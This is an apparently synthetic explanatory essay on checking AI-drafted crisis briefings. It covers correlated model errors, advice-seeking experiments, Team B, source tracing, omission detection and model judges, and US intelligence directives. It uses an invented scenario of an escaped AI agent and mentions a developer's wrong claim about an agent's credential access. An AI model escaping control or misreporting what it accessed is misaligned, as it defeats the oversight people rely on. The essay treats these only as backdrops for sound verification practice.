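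Different instructions can change a model's answer without making its errors independent. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, six models received different versions of the instructions in different runs, and the differences between runs accounted for at most 11% of the variance in their errors. Instructions may matter more for recommendations, since rewording a choice moved models from almost never picking one answer to picking it in most cases. But if an office rewords a request until the model disagrees with itself, it learns only that the answer depends on the wording and still doesn't know which version is right.

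None of these studies measured how much using different documents helps, though there is good reason to think it helps a lot. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 40% of the variance in a draft's errors comes from the documents, 30% from tendencies all models share, 20% from tendencies of the particular model and 10% from chance.

| How the second draft is made | Error correlation | What the two drafts are worth |
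|---|---|---|
| Same model, same documents | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| Another company's model, same documents | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Same model, separate documents | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Another company's model, separate documents | 0.3 | 1.5 |

With these shares, new documents help more than a new model. If the documents accounted for only 10%, a new model would help more. Their share is probably large in a crisis about AI, when most of the documents come from one developer. OpenAI wrongly told Services Australia by email that there was no evidence the agent had accessed credentials, and a second model that read the email would also have reported this.

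### Who asks, and what they do with the answer

A second opinion can only help leaders who read it. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, studied this with an online game in which 69 people in a university course played city managers. They made forecasts, such as how many applications a grant program would receive, then saw advice and could revise their answers. The game labeled the advice as coming from the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the researchers had written all of it beforehand.

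When participants saw advice from both AI systems, they gave a weight of 0.37 to the city's system, 0.28 to the personal assistant and 0.35 to their own first estimate in their final forecasts. They therefore used the second source without simply following either one. These weights are imprecise because they come from only 69 participants with two rounds each.

In ten other rounds, participants saw the city's advice automatically but had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal assistant's advice.

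| Code and time limit | Rounds in which participants tried | Rounds in which they got the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 characters, 10 seconds | 54% | 51% |
| 6 characters, 10 seconds | 49% | 43% |
| 8 characters, 10 seconds | 46% | 40% |
| 10 characters, 10 seconds | 43% | 30% |
| 10 characters, 8 seconds | 42% | 20% |

Twenty of the 69 participants never got the second opinion in these rounds, and only three got it every time. In the two rounds with the shortest code, 28 people got it neither time, 29 got it both times and only 12 got it once. This suggests that some people habitually seek another view and others don't. The rounds came in a fixed order, so boredom may explain part of the decline.

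Typing a code is only a rough substitute for a minister asking an aide for another memo, and students in a game have little at stake. Still, that small obstacle stopped many of them. Leaders may not read an analysis they have to ask for, even if it takes only four minutes to produce.

Liu and Sinchaisri also worked out how the first adviser should respond. Anyone can ask a popular chatbot the same question and see roughly what it will tell the leader, so an official can adjust the memo in advance. Suppose an official wants the leader to choose 55 on the strait's scale of restriction. The leader starts at 40, and the chatbot will say 30. If the leader combines the three figures as the participants did, the official has to recommend 88, because

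0.35 × 40 + 0.37 × 88 + 0.28 × 30 ≈ 55

Participants who saw only the city's advice gave it a weight of 0.65. A leader who gives it the same weight and doesn't ask the chatbot would end up at 55 if the official recommends just 63, but at 71 if the official recommends 88. The official therefore has the most trouble when unsure whether the leader will ask.

This helps the leader if the official is honest and the chatbot is wrong. In the game, the researchers sometimes shifted the city's advice to offset the personal assistant's error, and forecasts were on average 5.5 points closer to the truth, though this could be chance (95% interval from 15.4 points closer to 4.5 points further away). But an official who has an agenda and can predict the chatbot's answer may just exaggerate their own advice more.

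### Rival advisers before AI

Governments tried to organize disagreement long before they had language models. In 1972, the political scientist Alexander George proposed "multiple advocacy", in which advisers with different views argue in front of the president under rules that keep the contest fair. He had studied how the advisory process failed presidents, such as when nobody spoke for an unpopular option or the president depended on a single channel of information.

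George thought the system would work only if no adviser had far more influence, information or analytical help than the others, if the president took part, and if there was enough time for a real debate. He also wanted the national security adviser to act as a custodian who strengthens the weaker side without pushing a policy of their own.

Language models can help with the first condition, because a small office can now write a memo as polished as the Pentagon's. But they don't give that office more influence or better information. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the best-funded agencies to build the best systems, which could give the Defense Department even more influence in a crisis. The other two conditions depend on people and time, so faster drafting doesn't meet them.

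A model can generate arguments for an unpopular option when nobody else will make them, but it does so on instruction, like an assigned devil's advocate. In a 2001 experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups produced better ideas after hearing someone who sincerely disagreed than after hearing an assigned devil's advocate. A minister who knows that an aide asked for the model's objections may find them easy to dismiss.

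The best-known test of competing analysis took place in 1976. George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, let three panels of outsiders write their own assessments of Soviet forces using the same secret material as the agency's analysts. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes chaired the panel on Soviet aims, which is what most people mean by "Team B". Its members already thought the CIA was too optimistic. They concluded that the agency had wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans and had underestimated their drive for superiority.

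People still dispute whether this improved the analysis. Pipes maintained that the panel had corrected a blind spot about Soviet plans to fight and win a nuclear war. Critics point out that many of the panel's claims were wrong. It expected about 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the real number. When it found no sign of a new Soviet method of detecting submarines, it suggested that the Soviets might have one that American intelligence had missed. The CIA later found that it, too, had for years overestimated the pace of Soviet modernization.

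Team B shows that people with different assumptions can reach very different conclusions from the same documents, a difference that the formula's single number can hide. But in 1978 a Senate committee criticized the choice of members from only one side of the debate. If a panel would have reached an alarming conclusion whatever the evidence, the leader learns nothing about the evidence from its alarm. The same is true of a model told to attack the first memo, because it will object to good memos as well as bad ones. The leader can learn only from the content of the objections, and only if someone checks them.

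### Secrets, reading time and who decides

Bush could give Team B the CIA's secret files, but an opposition party or a small state usually has only public sources. These may be enough to analyze what sanctions would do to trade, but probably not to tell whether the navy has orders to leave on Thursday. A fluent memo won't show what information its drafter lacked. The *Design sketches* on strategic awareness concede that people with private information will keep a big advantage, and that such information is often most closely guarded where analysis would be most valuable. They also warn that if better analysis takes more computing power, the richest users may pull further ahead.

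A model on an unclassified government network, like an outsider, has no access to secret evidence. An official who disagrees with its memo can always reply that the secret evidence contradicts it, and the leader can't tell from the memo whether that is true.

Leaders also have little time to read. If a leader has ten minutes for a two-page briefing, a second one of the same length leaves five minutes for each and none for comparing them. In Chivvis and Kavanagh's workshop, the experts immediately wanted to know the reasons for the imagined AI's recommendation before they would rely on it. AI advice may therefore slow a decision, though the delay can be worthwhile if it leads people to consider an option they had overlooked.

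An aide can save the leader time by asking another model to merge the two memos or list their differences. But the leader then relies on the new document, which can drop a caveat or make the middle option look balanced, just as the original memos could. A merged memo may also turn "wait" and "send escorts" into "send a few escorts", which neither memo recommended and which might be worse than both.

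Someone also has to settle the disagreements that remain. Chivvis and Kavanagh think people will still have to do this, and George would have had his custodian run the debate. A commenter on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, who has worked in scenario planning, adds that much of the value of such exercises comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think. Officials who have only read two finished memos may be less prepared to decide than officials who argued over a single one.

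Cheap AI analysis makes a second opinion easier to get when the leader lacks an argument, option or comparison that is in available sources. If the first memo omits the insurance guarantee, a model with access to the Treasury's old files may well find it in minutes. If two models give different dates for the navy's departure, staff know which cable to check again. But if both models were given the same twelve cables and both recommend escorts, the leader has little more than one opinion.

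## Checks that can be made before the decision

Two models that read the same twelve cables can agree and both be wrong, so a leader needs other ways to check whether a memo is sound. Staff can start checking months before a crisis and continue until the leader reads the memo. They need several kinds of checks, because one that catches an invented cargo will miss a caveat the drafter left out.

### Before the crisis and during drafting

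Staff can do some of the analysis before a crisis. In case a strait is closed, they can work out how long fuel reserves would last, which ships could serve as escorts and what the law allows. For the next AI incident, they can write a list of questions, such as what share of its logs the developer has checked. This work takes days or weeks, but adds almost no time during the crisis. It can identify options that a hurried drafter would forget, such as the insurance guarantee. It also gives the leader an estimate of what would happen if they did nothing, made by people who weren't yet arguing for a particular response.

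Some of the best evidence for preparation comes from medicine. In 2013, Alexander Arriaga and colleagues published a trial in which 17 operating-room teams worked through 106 simulated emergencies. The teams missed 6% of life-saving steps when they had checklists and 23% when they worked from memory. But surgical emergencies resemble each other more than foreign crises do, and a prepared plan can't allow for what has changed since it was written. On August 1, 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted to send his army against Russia alone. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of so many men, and the existing plan sent most of them west against France.

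Once a model starts drafting, the software can save the model's name and version, the instructions and the documents. Doing this automatically takes no staff time. ODNI's citation standard for open sources, issued in December 2024, already covers AI services, according to Federal News Network. A sample citation from Babel Street, a software vendor, names the chatbot platform and quotes the whole request.

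With a record of the AI tool used and the instruction it was given, the Birmingham police could have quickly found out which tool had produced the invented football match. A record can also show that someone asked for "options that show resolve". But it doesn't show whether the answer is right, and it helps only if someone reads it before the decision. An office could print the instruction in two or three lines at the foot of the memo.

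### Following a claim back to its source

A link from each claim to its source lets a checker find invented statements. *Show Your Work*, by pangearesearch, explains that US intelligence analysts must provide numbered citations whenever a judgment, an estimate or a confidence level depends on a source. A model can add such links, but someone still has to open them, because AI research systems often cite pages after processing only excerpts.

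If it takes two minutes to open a source and compare it with the claim, checking a memo with 20 claims takes 40 minutes. Checking only the three claims that the recommendation depends on takes six minutes. That shorter check might have been enough to stop the report on the Chinese ship, whose central claim led back to a chatbot.

Checking a briefing's links does not reveal what the briefing left out. In the invented case of the escaped AI agent, a checker who followed every link in the reassuring Briefing A would still have approved it.

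A claim is easier to compare with its source if both use the same words for likelihood. *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, defines these words as ranges of probability. "Likely" means 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95% and "almost certain" 95 to 99%. A word search can therefore help find where a source's "likely" became "very likely" in the briefing. But the ranges are wide, so a leader who would act at 70% or above can't tell from "likely" whether to act.

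### Searching for what is missing

The simplest way to look for omissions is to read the sources and ask how many people support a claim, who disagrees, and what share of the evidence anyone has examined. A practiced reader might get through a dozen cables in 15 minutes, but not 300.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, propose a way to automate part of this search. Their program tests whether a summary depends on a particular fact in the source. For the embassy's cable about the strait, it would work as follows:

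1. Someone picks a fact to test, such as that neither harbor official has seen an order.
2. The program makes up to three copies of the cable that change only this fact. One might state that both officials have seen an order.
3. A language model reads the original cable and calculates how probable each word of the finished summary is. It writes nothing new.
4. The model repeats the calculation with each altered copy.
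5. The program averages the drops in probability. A large drop suggests that the summary contains the fact, and little or no drop suggests that it doesn't.

For one altered copy, the calculation is

dependence = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

where S is the summary, X is the original source, X′ is the altered one and ℓ is the average logarithm of the probabilities of the summary's words. To take invented numbers, a summary that mentions the missing order might fall from −1.20 to −1.28, which gives a dependence of 0.08. A summary that leaves it out might fall only to −1.21, which gives 0.01.

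Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary contained a fact and the other left it out or made it vague, for example by turning "nearly three quarters" of primary schools into "a large share". Their main measure was how often a randomly drawn summary with an omission got a higher omission score than a randomly drawn one without, which would be 50% by guessing. Their method reached 76.4 to 82.5% with four small open models. The best of the other methods they tried, which compared the fact only with the summary's text, reached 64%.

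That score still leaves many false alarms. If the scores of both kinds of summary follow bell curves of equal width, 82.5% corresponds to catching about three quarters of omissions and wrongly flagging about a quarter of the facts that the summary contains. If four of 20 facts were missing, staff would get about seven warnings, three of them correct, and one omission would go unflagged.

The method also did better on numbers than on the caveats a leader most needs. With one altered copy per fact, one model scored 88.8% on quantities, 76.6% on qualifications and 71.9% on reasons for decisions, though each group had only 20 to 24 pairs.

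A more serious weakness is that the program reacts partly to wording the summary shares with the source, so it may wrongly flag a caveat that the summary expresses in its own words. When the researchers reworded a fact in the source without changing its meaning, the summary's probability often fell as well. In one case, replacing "simple" with "straightforward" reversed the result. After the researchers subtracted the effect of rewording, the four models' scores with one altered copy dropped from 71–78% to 59–62%.

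Each test covered at most 3,500 characters of source text, or about a page. The calculation needs only two to four passes by the model per fact, but Karkehabadi and colleagues' method doesn't choose the facts, so someone has to. For a two-page memo, a person who already knows which caveat to look for can check for it faster by reading the memo. The program could be more useful between crises, when an office could run it on hundreds of old summaries to learn what kind of fact its model tends to drop.

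### Asking one model to judge another's summary

An office without time to read the sources might ask a second model which of two summaries is better. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, studied how models make this choice. They took 562 articles with human summaries of about 100 words, had models write summaries of the same length, and asked nine models to pick the better of the two. Each of the nine saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a choice only if it was the same both times.

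The judges rarely chose the human summary. For all but one judge, the preference for the model's summary grew as the two summaries shared less wording. This preference appeared even when the model was very small. When the two summaries were similar, the judges often picked whichever came first, or whichever came last.

No people rated these summaries, so the judges may sometimes have been right. In the test by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, however, human readers usually ranked human-written summaries above those of much stronger models. The nine judges were also small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters where the size is known, so the largest models may judge differently.

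A model asked to choose between an official's summary and a machine's may pick the machine's even if it leaves out an attaché's dissent that the official's version includes in clumsy prose. That is a reason not to let a model make the choice, and Fang and colleagues advise against relying on a simple comparison. Staff can instead give the model a narrower task: "List every disagreement in these cables, and quote the sentence in the memo that reports it." A person can check each quotation in seconds. The model may still miss a disagreement, but staff won't be relying on it to judge which summary is better written.

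### Testing the option list

A drafter can list the options that someone considered and dropped, and give the reason for each. This might take five minutes if the drafter kept notes. In the case of the escaped agent, the list would include isolating the data center, which was dropped because of the hospital booking system. The leader could then ask whether the hospital can take bookings by phone for two days.

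A list of rejected options can't include one that nobody considered. A model asked to write the list afterwards will also tend to supply plausible rejected options and reasons, whether or not anyone discussed them. In Simonson's experiment, an unavailable battery made a similar one more popular, so rejected options can change how the others look. Staff could reduce this risk by putting the rejected options on a separate page for the leader to read after the main list.

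The order of the options and the wording of the outcomes can both change what a model recommends. If the memo includes a model's recommendation, staff can test it by reversing the options and by describing outcomes as losses instead of gains. Testing each order with each wording requires four runs, each in a new chat, and takes a few minutes. If the recommendation changes between runs, staff can remove it or tell the leader that it depends on the order or wording.

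Even if all four versions agree, the recommendation may still be wrong, because a false claim about the cargo or a missing option would affect all of them.

### A named person who may object

Before the leader sees the memo, one named official can take ten minutes to read it along with the main sources and write down any objection. This can catch things that no document contains, as when an admiral knows that the nearest frigates are three days away or a diplomat knows about a promise to an ally. The check works less well if the official reads only the memo. It also works less well if the official plays devil's advocate, since sincere dissent led to better ideas than role-played dissent in Nemeth's experiment.

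The leader also has to see the objection. In the October 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq, the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, correctly, with the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. In July 2003, a White House official told reporters that President Bush and his national security adviser had not read the footnotes in the 90-page document. A two-sentence statement of the dissent on the first page, with the dissenter's name and telephone number, would have been harder to miss.

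People who fear for their jobs may not object at all. ODNI has an ombuds who confidentially hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. Analysts from other agencies normally have to exhaust their own agency's procedures first, so a complaint to the ombuds is unlikely to change a memo that is due in an hour.

### What present rules require

ICD 203 already requires several of these checks from US intelligence analysts. Congress ordered such standards after investigations into the September 11 attacks and the faulty intelligence on Iraqi weapons (Belfer Center, 2024). Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, acknowledge important contrary information and report significant disagreements between agencies. They must also assess "alternatives", but ODNI uses the word to mean rival explanations, such as an exercise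 or a blockade, rather than courses of action.

ICD 203 binds the intelligence agencies, and ODNI reviews samples of their work. But much of the directive is worded as what analysts "should" do, and some of it is vague. The National Intelligence University found that agencies struggled with the 2007 version because it didn't define levels of confidence. The directive doesn't mention AI, but it doesn't exempt assessments that a model helped to write.

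A newer directive, ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (ODNI, 2025), normally requires the agencies to tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. The agencies must also keep inputs and outputs traceable as far as practicable and let staff reject what the AI recommends. Most of these requirements don't apply to free public chatbots that an agency uses on the same terms as everyone else. The directive is partly based on a Biden-era memorandum that President Trump has since revoked along with "associated guidance", and it is unclear whether that phrase includes ICD 505.

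Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, 2026. It binds the national security agencies but gives outsiders no right to enforce it. He told the agencies to adopt AI faster and ensure it is reliable and controllable, and he made commanders and agency heads accountable for its lawful use. He also ordered a detailed policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days. The memorandum contains no rule on how to draft, label or check a briefing or an option list.

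In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, approve of the memorandum's decision to place accountability within the chain of command. Nguyen adds that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it, and Horowitz questions whether people will trust this White House to carry out the policy. Accountability also works mainly after a decision has been made. A minister who will have to answer for the decision has a motive to look for any caveat missing from the briefing, but still needs someone to find it.

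*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) sets out five principles for policymaking in general: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Under these principles, officials should check a model's claims against original sources, make a named person answerable for each decision the model contributed to, look for views it underrepresents, and disclose more about its use the more it affects the substance. Fourie and colleagues disclose that a model wrote the first draft of their own summary table. The principles are voluntary, and the paper doesn't test whether they improve decisions or explain how to apply them in a crisis.

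| Rule | Who must follow it | Does it cover AI-drafted options? |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 | US intelligence agencies | No, it covers intelligence analysis |
| ICD 505 | US intelligence agencies, if it is still in force | Only if an intelligence agency drafts them |
| NSPM-11 | US national security agencies | It covers the AI tools but has no rule for option lists |
| CRAFT | Nobody, it is voluntary | In general terms, as part of policy drafting |

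The most detailed binding rules therefore apply to the people who, by long convention, don't write option lists. Neither intelligence directive covers a National Security Council aide who asks a model for three ways to respond to the strait's closure.

### Whether a crisis leaves time

Checks take time, and delay can do more harm than a flawed memo. If ships are under fire, an hour spent on footnotes may lead to deaths. ODNI partly allows for this by listing timeliness among its standards and letting analysts adapt the others to their deadline, but it doesn't specify which to drop.

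Whether an hour of checks is worthwhile depends on the chance of finding an error that would change the decision. Suppose 5% of drafts contain such an error and an hour of checks finds half of them. The checks would prevent a wrong decision in 2.5% of cases, or one in 40. They are worthwhile if an hour's delay does less than one fortieth of the harm of a wrong decision. That is probably true before boarding a foreign ship that will be in reach all day, but not when a missile will land in 20 minutes. Using a model may also have already saved the hour, if it drafted in minutes what used to take people a morning.

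Suppose Briefing A on the escaped AI agent has to reach the leader in one hour, and an aide and an engineer are available to check it. The times are invented, and no one has tested this schedule.

| Minutes | Aide | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Lists the facts that would reverse the advice if they were false or missing | Does the same separately |
| 5–20 | Opens the sources for the three claims that matter most | Calls the developer with the questions prepared before the crisis |
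| 20–30 | Searches the developer's notice for numbers, victims and caveats | Asks the model again with the options reversed and reworded |
| 30–40 | Adds the dropped options and what will happen if the leader waits | Writes any objection in three sentences |
| 40–50 | Corrects the memo and attaches the model's name, instructions and documents | Compares the corrected memo with the sources |
| 50–60 | Gives the memo to the leader | Answers the leader's questions |

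The aide spends the first 15 minutes checking sources and finds no error, because everything in Briefing A is true. The engineer's call reveals that the developer has checked only 40% of its logs and that one investigator can't explain an entry. The aide then searches for more information and finds the allied power company and the internet access that begins on Wednesday. Spending the same hour on the alarming Briefing B would turn up the reassuring facts that it leaves out.

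To finish within the hour, the aide and the engineer skip the links for all the minor claims, the omission-tracing program, a model's verdict on which summary is better, and a complete second briefing. They also don't polish the prose. If they had only ten minutes, the aide could open the source for the one claim the leader would not act without, and the engineer could ask the developer how much it had checked and who disagreed.

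The leader can sometimes gain more time by taking a step that is easy to undo. For example, the leader could halt the training run for a day so that the staff could spend that day on the checks they had dropped.
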